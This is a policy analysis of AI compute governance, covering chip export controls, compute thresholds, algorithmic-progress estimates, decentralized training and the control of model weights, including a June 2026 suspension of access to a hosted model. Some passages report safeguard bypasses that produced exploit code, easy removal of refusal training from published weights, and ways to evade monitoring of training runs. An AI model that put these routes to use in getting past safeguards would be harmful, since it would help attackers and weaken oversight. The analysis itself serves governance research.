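Those priorities are older than the American rules. China founded its main lithography company, SMEE, in 2002 and announced the "Made in China 2025" plan in 2015. *The impact of the US-China chip ban on third parties* (Klement, 2026) cites a European Commission study that found China's share of the global semiconductor industry rose by 18 percent between 2017 and 2023. Klement takes this as evidence that the restrictions failed, but most of the increase could have come before October 2022. The figure also covers all kinds of chips, while the AI controls target only the most advanced.

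CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* points out that China became a leader in electric cars with foreign technology. Tesla helped build up China's suppliers, and it trained workers who later joined its Chinese competitors. Similarly, selling American chips to China would not necessarily have kept the country dependent on them.

China's response to the H20 also weakens Huang's argument. When the United States allowed sales again, China restricted imports, so it was willing to give up available American chips to build its own industry. The sales would still have strengthened Chinese AI companies in the meantime.

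Export controls probably speed up the switch to Chinese products, mostly where those products were already close to good enough. They have had less of this effect in lithography, where chipmakers still prefer ASML machines whenever they can get them and engineering takes years regardless of demand. Wessner (2026) concludes in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China but cannot give the United States a lasting lead. Frequent reversals may be the worst option, because new restrictions discourage Chinese buyers from relying on American chips, while relaxing the restrictions shortens the delay.

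### When China will have enough, and when a small group will

China is unlikely to match American chip production this decade. Epoch AI calculates that even if China's memory factories expand 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 12 to 18 percent of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

A constant or growing American lead would not keep China from reaching a particular dangerous capability. Those 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents would be more than half of Nvidia's 2026 production. China already has a great deal of computing power. At the end of 2025, its smuggled chips alone roughly equaled the computing power of xAI, a leading American developer, although they were spread among many owners. Because of algorithmic progress, China could have enough computing power for a specific purpose many years before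 it has as much as the United States.

Forecasts about Chinese factories have little bearing on what a small company or criminal group can do, because in most countries it can legally buy or rent chips instead of making them. At about $40,000 for each B300, the chips for a cluster at the November rule's threshold would cost less than $9 million. Even in China, where buyers depend on the black market, companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, one seller told The New York Times.

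Money is the main obstacle for such a group. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, and 10,000 B300s would cost about $400 million, not counting servers, buildings or electricity. Export controls add little to that obstacle outside the restricted countries.

Controls on individual chips would face the same problem as the controls on supercomputers: there are too many to control easily. Nvidia is making nearly six million AI chips in 2026. Governments can still notice a giant data center, but to find a few hundred chips they would have to track every chip after it is sold, perhaps by requiring it to report its location.

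## Large training runs

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model from data. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations needs about 32,000 H100 chips working for 90 days at an average of 40 percent of their top speed. Each chip and its supporting equipment draw 1.4 to 2 kilowatts, so the whole run draws 45 to 64 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of American homes.

A large training run uses so much electricity that it is hard to hide from the company that supplies it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists other signs. Cloud companies already record, for billing, how many chips each customer uses and for how long. Infrared images can show the heat of an undeclared data center. Software that monitors power use and network traffic has recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy, although nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise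 their work.

### Laws that count operations

Regulators measure a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Developers can estimate this number before they start. For each token, or piece of a word, in the data, training takes roughly six operations per model weight. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A law based on this number can apply before anyone knows what the model will be able to do.

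A compute threshold is an amount of computing above which a legal duty or prohibition applies. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP has "high impact capabilities." Since August 2025, the developer of such a model has had to assess and reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

President Biden's 2023 order on AI required companies to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and clusters capable of more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California later used the same training threshold in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. Developers whose training runs exceed the threshold must publish safety information and report serious incidents.

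None of these rules forbids a training run. Ansari adds that the European and US federal rules relied on figures from the developers themselves, with no independent way to check them. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett proposes a much stricter system in which governments would ban runs above a threshold, move every large cluster into a monitored data center and track new chips from the factory. That could keep a dangerous capability out of reach only as long as developing it takes more computing power than an unmonitored cluster can supply.

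### Why the same capability needs less computing

Some algorithmic progress has come in large steps. One came in 2017 with the transformer, a type of neural network that replaced an older type called the LSTM in most language models. Another came in 2022, when researchers found that developers had been building models too large for the amount of training data. Correcting this reduced the computing needed for leading models of the time by a factor of two to four.

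Better data also reduces the computing needed to train a capable model. Developers filter out poor text and use existing models to write new examples aimed at the skills they want. In distillation, they train one model on the outputs of another so that it gains some of the other's abilities. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities and took 3 percent as much computing to train. That figure excludes the computing used to train the larger model.

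### Threefold or sixtyfold a year

Estimates of the overall rate differ enormously. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used results for 231 models published from 2012 to 2023. They looked at how well each model predicted text from Wikipedia and a standard language dataset, and fitted a formula for its error, $L$:

$$L = \frac{A}{N_{\text{eff}}^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\beta}}$$

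Here $N_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of weights in the model and $D_{\text{eff}}$ is the amount of training data, each multiplied by an efficiency factor that grows at a constant rate every year. The other letters are constants. More weights or more data reduce the error, and the efficiency factors account for newer models doing better with the same number of weights and the same amount of data. The best fit implied that the computing needed for a given error halves about every 8.4 months, which is a 2.7-fold fall each year. People usually round this to three.

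Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, studied models released from 2023 to 2025, measuring their ability by an average of ten tests instead of by text prediction. For each score, Scher measured how quickly the smallest amount of training compute used to reach it fell. The median rate of decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gave about 60-fold. As a check, Scher compared two Alibaba models released seven and a half months apart. The newer one scored higher with about a tenth of the training compute, a pace of roughly 40-fold a year.

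Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 study, reviewed these and other estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) and settled on 10-fold.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in computing needed | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (95 percent, with updated data) | Text prediction, 2012–2023 |
| Scher (2025) | 16- or 60-fold, with an overall guess of 20 | 2 to 200 (80 percent, for the guess) | Test scores, 2023–2025 |
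| Ho (2026) | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80 percent) | Judgment from several studies |

The disagreement is partly about what to count. Ho and colleagues measured only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Scher's test scores also reflect post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and reason through problems. Scher also included distilled models, reasoning that developers will normally use existing models to help train new ones. Including them is right for judging a control if the outsider can get access to a stronger model, but it is less useful for measuring how quickly the leaders can do something new.

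Scher's higher figure also rests on very little data. For one score, the computing needed appeared to fall 30,000-fold a year, based on less than seven months of data. The first model to reach that score was Grok 3, from Elon Musk's xAI, which had used a huge amount of computing. About a week later Anthropic released a model that reached the same score with much less, and nobody thinks methods improved that much in a week. Only three scores had more than two years of data, and the computing needed for them fell 9-, 11- and 16-fold a year. Even the 11- and 16-fold figures are probably too high, because the data left out some weak early models that had reached those scores with less computing.

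Commenters on Scher's post raised other problems. Newer developers may tune their models to do well on popular tests, and reasoning models get higher scores partly by using more computing power when they run. But one critic who called the method unreliable still forecast a 13-fold fall over the following year for one of the scores, so the practical disagreement was fairly small.

The statistical studies also have weaknesses. They often assume that every developer has equally good methods at any given time. According to Ho, another researcher showed that, because of this assumption, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than one of Ho's papers had estimated.

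Some methods also save a larger share of computing in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training old and new types of model at different sizes. An LSTM needed 6.3 times as much computing as a modern transformer at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP, and 26 times as much at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. Extending the trend to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP gives a more than 20,000-fold saving. Nearly three-quarters of the total improvement, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from the switch to transformers.

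If this is right, companies made much of their progress by getting more out of a few old inventions as they built bigger models, rather than by steadily inventing new ones. Someone with a small cluster would benefit less than the usual estimates imply. But the experiments stopped at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, so the 20,000-fold figure depends on a trend continuing over another 100,000-fold increase in compute.

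For a forecast of several years, 10-fold seems more reasonable than 60-fold, because it is close to what Scher's longest series show and allows for post-training, which the threefold estimate leaves out.

### The price of using AI

Better chips reduce training costs much less than better methods do. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, cites an Epoch AI estimate that computing performance per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year. If better methods also cut the computing needed 10-fold a year, a given capability would become 13 times cheaper to train each year.

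By coincidence, the best-known figure for how fast AI is getting cheaper to use is also 13-fold. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. Prices fell faster for mathematics, by 16- to 19-fold a year, and more slowly for games, by 7- to 10-fold.

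These are prices for using a finished model, and they can fall without training becoming any cheaper. A company may cut its profit margin or sell at a loss to attract customers. It can also use extra computing to train a small model that performs well and is cheap to run, which raises the training cost while lowering the price. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tried to separate better methods from these other causes by looking only at open models, to reduce the effects of competition on price, and by removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The remaining improvement was about threefold a year.

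The measured rate of decline also depends on which price is used. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built an index from the posted prices of 3,208 models. Quality-adjusted prices roughly halved each year, a much slower fall than Roodman and Bye found for the cheapest model at each score. The price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models produce many more tokens.

### A worked example with sixteen chips

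Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train today, and someone outside the controls has sixteen H100s, which fit in two servers. Each chip can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. At 40 percent use for a year, the sixteen supply

$$16 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 3.15 \times 10^{7} \approx 2 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP}$$

This is 500 times too little. The closing window formula then gives the years until the requirement falls to what the chips can supply. The table also shows a capability that takes 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP today, and an owner who replaces the chips as computing gets cheaper.

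| Yearly fall in computing needed | Years, from 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Years, from 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Years, from 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP with hardware improving 1.3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.6 | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| 10-fold | 1.7 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 60-fold | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

The owner must then spend another year on the run. A larger cluster shortens the wait. About 760 H100s, the threshold in the November 2026 export rule, can perform almost 10<sup>25</sup> operations in a year. If the compute required falls 10-fold each year, they could train the 10<sup>26</sup> capability after waiting about a year.

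These dates assume that the outsider learns the best methods as soon as the leaders do. Leading companies keep many of their methods secret and spend billions of dollars on data that a small group could not afford, both of which could delay the outsider by years. The estimates also come from general tests, and a particular dangerous skill may get cheaper to train at a different rate. Nobody knows how much computing it would take to train such a skill.

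The yearly fall may not stay constant either. Roodman and Bye found that the price of reaching a new level of performance falls at 75-fold a year at first, but at only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Training costs might follow a similar pattern, since developers find the easy savings first. In that case, an outsider who starts close to the requirement would catch up quickly, while one who starts far behind would wait longer than the table suggests.

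Other developments would make the dates earlier. A new type of model could need far less computing, as the transformer did. An outsider with access to a stronger model could distill it, and an outsider who obtained a finished model would not need to train anything.

The dates look close compared with the time needed to build better controls. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop tamper-resistant counters that record how much computing a chip has done, and that it would take another 4 years for enough chips to have them. Even at the slowest rate in the table, sixteen chips would be enough to reach the 10<sup>26</sup> capability at about the earliest time that enough chips could have these counters.

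### Training over slow connections

An outsider could also combine many small clusters. In ordinary training, the chips exchange updates to the model's weights after every step, and a step may take only seconds. This is easy inside a data center but impractical over the internet. At two bytes per weight, a model with 72 billion weights takes up about 144 gigabytes, which takes 19 minutes to send at one gigabit per second.

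Methods such as DiLoCo, from Google DeepMind, reduce how often the clusters have to communicate. Each cluster trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps. The clusters then combine the changes to their copies and continue from the result. A nineteen-minute delay matters much less if it happens once every several hours, and researchers can also compress the changes before sending them.

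In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used such a method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on computers in several countries. The largest example Barnett cites is Covenant-72B, a 2026 model with 72 billion weights that volunteers trained over the internet. Training a model of that size on a trillion tokens takes about 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. This is twice what the sixteen chips could supply in a year, but less than 1/200 of 10<sup>26</sup>.

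Distributed training does not reduce the total computing needed. Finishing a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in a year would take 500 clusters of sixteen H100s, or 8,000 chips. Newer chips with the same total speed would cost more than $90 million. A government or a rich company could hide its chips by spreading them across small clusters, but a small group could not afford them.

Training also becomes less efficient as the copies drift apart, and they drift further with more clusters and longer gaps between exchanges. In the simplest version, every cluster needs enough memory for the whole model, so Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters. Barnett also suggests asking internet providers to look for the regular bursts of data that such training produces, though competent operators might disguise them.

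### Reasoning when the model runs

The training thresholds also exclude the computing that models use to answer users, although California's counts later fine-tuning as well as the original run. Many models now work through a problem at length before answering, and the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* describes how their accuracy on many tasks improves with the amount spent on running them. A model below a threshold could therefore do something that regulators expected only from a larger one.

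Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained about as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from 10 times more training compute. That gain alone would make a model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations equivalent to one trained with 10<sup>26</sup>, though probably not on every kind of task.

How much this weakens control depends on how much reasoning the dangerous task needs. Scher thinks the cost will rarely stop anyone, and cites a study in which models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. Scher's critic replied that the cost does matter for the hardest tasks models can do. Barnett notes that only large clusters could do tasks that take enormous amounts of reasoning, and governments might already be monitoring those clusters. A threshold on training is therefore weakest against someone who needs to solve a hard problem only once, such as finding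 one serious software flaw.

### Control of the frontier and control of a fixed danger

Better methods also help the leading companies, as Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argued in 2023 and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* repeated in 2024. When training becomes more efficient, an outsider can match the previous best performance with less computing, but a leader can use the same methods in a much larger run and move further ahead. The most capable models may therefore stay with a few companies, and those companies will usually discover a dangerous capability first.

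The argument is sound but incomplete, because leading developers have also been increasing their computing faster than chips get cheaper. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) reports that the computing used in the largest runs had been growing 4.5-fold a year, and forecasts about 3.5-fold in future. The table below uses the lower figure for the leader. The outsider has the sixteen chips and a budget to replace them as better ones come out, and both benefit from a 10-fold yearly gain in efficiency.

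| | Today | In three years |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's computing | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 4.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |
| Outsider's computing | 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | 4.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP |
| Leader's advantage | 500 times | Nearly 10,000 times |
| What the outsider's computing is worth at today's efficiency | 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | 4.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |

The leader's advantage grows about twentyfold, but the outsider can now train a model that would take 4.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today. If a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today is enough to help someone make a biological weapon, the outsider has that help, even though the leader's model is far better. The leader's model may be useful for defense, and society will have had a few years to prepare. But a better model does not automatically stop a virus, so whether that is enough depends on the weapon.

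Regulators therefore face opposite pressures when they update a threshold. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the European threshold to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, because the largest runs keep growing and a fixed number will cover more companies over time. Raising the threshold makes sense if the law is meant for the leading developers, but a law meant to keep a particular capability out of reach would have to lower it. If the computing needed for that capability falls 10-fold each year, a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would have to drop to 10<sup>23</sup> within three years, and would then cover clusters of fewer than ten H100s running for a year.

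### Could governments slow the progress itself?

A government might try to avoid this by slowing the search for better methods. Researchers need computing for their experiments, so limits on computing could in principle slow them down.

Barnett's 2025 study tested this idea by estimating how much computing researchers had used to develop 36 pre-training improvements found in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half could still have been developed if nobody could use more computing than it took to train the 2019 model GPT-2, or own more than eight H100s. A quarter needed almost no computing, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, which sixteen H100s could now perform in under two hours.

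These figures leave out failed experiments, the larger runs that later showed which ideas were worth keeping, and methods that companies have kept secret. But researchers under a strict limit would probably find more efficient methods, as scientists with poor computers did during the Cold War.

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson is more optimistic about such limits, because the improvements that help large models most tend to need the most computing power to find and test. The transformer only partly fits this pattern. Its inventors needed little computing power, but other researchers had to train much larger models to learn how valuable it was.

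Research also needs more computing than it used to. Barnett found that experiments for new methods used about 2.5 times as much each year, leaving aside those that needed almost none. If that continues, the typical experiment in 2028 will take about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and a strict limit on computing would slow research more than it would have in the past. But there might still be enough improvements that take little computing to find for the computing needed to reach a given capability to keep falling.

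Barnett concludes that limits on computing would have to come with legal limits on research. Governments could track the fairly small number of people able to make major advances and interview them about their work. Such rules would be hard to enforce on a researcher who moved to an uncooperative country, and much less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves.

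## AI model weights

A training run produces a file of model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who has the file can run the model without repeating the training. Weights are fairly easy to control while the developer has the only copies, because few companies can afford to make a leading model. Once copies spread, weights are harder to control than chips or large training runs.

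Amazon's Ergo shows how easily a user can obtain a model's weights. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks it as the best American open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone may download. Its 1.1 trillion weights take up 1.1 terabytes at one byte each, a common format. They fit on a portable drive and take about two and a half hours to send at one gigabit per second.

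Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training one. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so sixteen of them can hold Ergo, while a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes about 32,000. In the earlier example, the owner of sixteen H100s needed nearly four years to train a model as good as the one that run produces, even with methods improving tenfold a year. If someone publishes the model, the same owner could run it within about a day.

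A developer who publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily. Publishing the weights also lets users keep their data private and adapt the model to their own work, and some safety research requires access to the weights.

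### Publication, theft and distillation

Developers themselves published most of the weights now in wide circulation. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back its weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai gave selected security firms access first. It then released the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The model has 320 billion weights, so a single server with eight H100s can run it.

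In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests but never worked against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer. The comparison is also of limited importance because stronger safeguards would probably not have lasted long after the model's weights were published.

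Theft is the second route. A company that sells access to a model has to keep copies of the weights wherever it runs the model, so it must protect them on many machines and from many employees. The weights' size helps, because if the company limits outgoing traffic from those machines to 10 megabits per second, copying 1.1 terabytes takes ten days, which gives the company time to notice. But a thief has to succeed only once. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within two weeks someone had posted them online.

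A stolen model would come without some of its safeguards. Anthropic sells one underlying model in two versions: Fable 5, for general use, and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and is for trusted cybersecurity partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable's protections include classifiers, separate AI systems that block dangerous requests. A thief who took the weights would not have to run the classifiers. A stolen model would also work as soon as the thief had enough chips, whereas Pakistan still needed years of engineering after Khan stole the centrifuge drawings.

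Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, doesn't require the other model's weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Anthropic has often accused foreign developers such as DeepSeek of distilling its models. Distillation needs only the access that customers buy, so a company can make it harder but probably can't prevent it without turning away real customers.

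People disagree about how much ability distillation transfers. A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that distilled models do well on selected tests but "do not replicate the full performance of the original." Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this had recently stopped being consistently true, citing the cybersecurity skills of an earlier GLM model. This is probably partly because developers also do their own training. Z.ai, for instance, had GLM-5.3 practice cyber tasks in controlled environments. Distillation therefore reduces the work of catching up, but the developer still has to pay for a training run.

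### Three months or seven

Analysts measure the delay by finding when a closed model, one that its owner offers only as a service, first reached the best open-weight model's score. Raschka did this with an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. For Ergo, the delay was 177 days.

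The delay grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The delay at release followed no steady trend among earlier open-weight models. It was 71 days for Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, and 95 days for Kimi K3 in 2026.

The delay seems to be longer for cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared models for Epoch AI in October 2026 on an index that combines several cyber tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the scores in *The Epoch Brief*. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). The best closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores depend on only a few tests.

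AISI ran its own tests in mid-2026 on GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June. On 70 short tasks, the model did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers this second result weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. For open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months behind closed models.

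The measured delay between closed and open models can also depend on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared models on 17 tests and found a much longer delay on tests with private questions. Developers can tune a model to do well on public questions, even unintentionally.

| Estimate | Ability measured | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 3 (6 for the best American model) |
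| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 on average since January 2026 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General | 4–6 on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 |

Raschka's and Barry's estimates differ partly because of timing. Barry measured GLM-5.3 in October, but Z.ai had published its weights around the end of August, when it was roughly five months behind. The rest of the difference is probably because the lag varies by skill. In April 2026, two closed models made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had ever seen, and open-weight developers needed time to match them.

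All these estimates count from the day a closed model became available to customers or partners. Companies usually have a model for some time before that, so the full delay between when an ability first appears and its publication is longer. The extra time gives defenders longer to prepare only if the developer warns them or lets them use the model early.

Most people still cannot run a model that needs sixteen H100s, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found in August 2025 that models small enough for a single consumer graphics chip match the best models' performance within a year. If that finding still holds, an ability could go from a closed model to a rented server in three to seven months and to a gaming computer within about a year. The finding concerns general tests, though, and small models may do worse on long tasks such as a complete cyberattack.

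### What could lengthen the delay

Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, so restricting their access to chips could slow the release of new ones. The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot now relies on Nvidia chips in overseas data centers and expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost them entirely.

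If the time between Moonshot's releases went from six months to twelve, the average delay would rise by three months, even if every new model started as close to the best closed ones as before. This is because the delay grows by a day each day between releases. With fewer chips, new models would probably start further behind. But any of Moonshot's competitors could publish a better model in between.

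Amazon's release of Ergo limits what chip restrictions can accomplish. Amazon faces no such restrictions, and Ergo was six months behind the best closed model. If every Chinese developer stopped publishing, open models would still be only about six months behind as long as American companies kept releasing models like Ergo.

The effect of curbs on distillation is harder to predict. They would hurt developers that mostly copy other models, but would have less effect on a developer that can train a skill directly, as Z.ai did with hacking. Companies would also have to detect distillation spread across many accounts.

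### Controlling the file

The Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration abandoned in May 2025, would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It exempted published weights and closed models less powerful than the best published one. The rule would therefore have covered fewer closed models as open-weight models improved. The best published model would have marked the lower limit of control, much like the lower bound of controllability for supercomputers.

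Exempting published weights made some sense, since licensing cannot control a file that anyone can download. But the exemption also let developers avoid the licence by publishing the weights for everyone, including the countries the rule was meant to exclude.

China proposed its own controls on 16 October 2026. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the draft lists 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use them through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk.

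Since the best open-weight models are Chinese, this list could eventually affect the supply of published weights more than any American rule. For now, it does not seem designed to stop publication. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

### The directive of June 2026

The United States tried to control access to hosted models on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to cut off both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time, so it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was disabling both models for everyone.

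The letter followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that less capable models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could also write the exploit code. According to S&P Global, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told members of Congress that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks.

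If Anthropic's tests were right, the behavior that prompted the order would have met the old standard for foreign availability. The government may still have feared that a more powerful bypass would expose Mythos's other capabilities, which no open-weight model could match in June. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged that GLM-5.2, released four days after the letter, was probably the best open-weight model at cyber tasks but still well behind the strongest American models.

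Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government often sends such letters about chip sales to China but had never issued one this broad. The letter applied to foreigners from every country, although it cited a regulation on military intelligence in only a few, including Russia and China. It also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology.

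Under export law, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export. Harvard Law Review doubted that answering a user's questions amounts to a release. The user never sees the weights, and the government has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce could argue that distillation lets users extract a model's abilities from its answers, but people can also laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, and the rules on releases within the country exclude that version. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the government's authority plausible. An employee who handles the weights themselves, rather than only using the model, probably receives controlled technology.

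The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. It had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future models. The Commerce Department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments, according to DW.

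The events of June indicate that a hosted model is easier to shut down completely than software that people can copy, although Tech Policy Press suggested that governments may find access to a hosted model even harder to regulate. After receiving one letter, the company ended access worldwide within hours, and it could later restore it. No government could have cut off access to GLM-5.3 that way. The hard part was admitting some users while excluding others. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that many people reach a model indirectly, through office software or automated systems that send it requests.

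The shutdown by itself gained little time. On 4 November, 145 days after the letter, Moonshot published a model that scored higher than Fable 5 on Raschka's general measure. By the end of August, GLM-5.3 was close in cybersecurity to Mythos Preview, the version Anthropic had given to selected partners in April. Uren (2026) had argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that open-weight models had already made the restrictions pointless, but this was premature by at least two months.

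### Is this encryption again?

The June directive resembled the encryption rules of the 1990s in many ways. Anyone can copy weights as easily as PGP, and foreign developers offer alternatives. As in the 1990s, the restrictions mostly hurt ordinary users. Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5, but an attacker could still use a Chinese model. There may also be a similar free speech argument. One company that sued over the directive claimed that the models are informational materials, which Congress has protected from some sanctions.

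A leading AI model is much harder to replace than encryption software. One programmer wrote PGP from published methods, but building a leading model takes thousands of chips and a large team. New foreign models come from a handful of companies, some of which depend on chips that the United States restricts. Governments can therefore slow future models in a way they never could with encryption, but chip restrictions do nothing about models already published.

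Users also need computing power. PGP ran on any personal computer of its day, whereas a group that wants to run Ergo must buy or rent about sixteen H100s, and many more to run a large team of AI agents. This barrier is low for a government or an organized criminal group, and falls as smaller models improve. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed models of similar ability.

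A copied model also becomes outdated faster than a copied encryption program. Good encryption from 1991 can still protect a message, but a model from 2026 will soon be far behind the best ones. Defenders with better models may find and fix the software flaws that the older model could exploit, but the fixes work only where people install them. They don't help with dangers that remain as models improve, such as instructions for making a pathogen.

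### Harm so far

Software companies often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn such fixes for Firefox into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The test was controlled and doesn't show how often criminals do the same.

The best evidence of real attacks comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. On 24 November 2026 it described "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would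 have prevented nearly all of them.

The rise began soon after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, but the timing is weak evidence that the model caused it. Attackers were also using closed models, and the agency did not separate the two. Even so, a control meant to keep the newest abilities scarce would not have stopped attacks that use old methods more cheaply.

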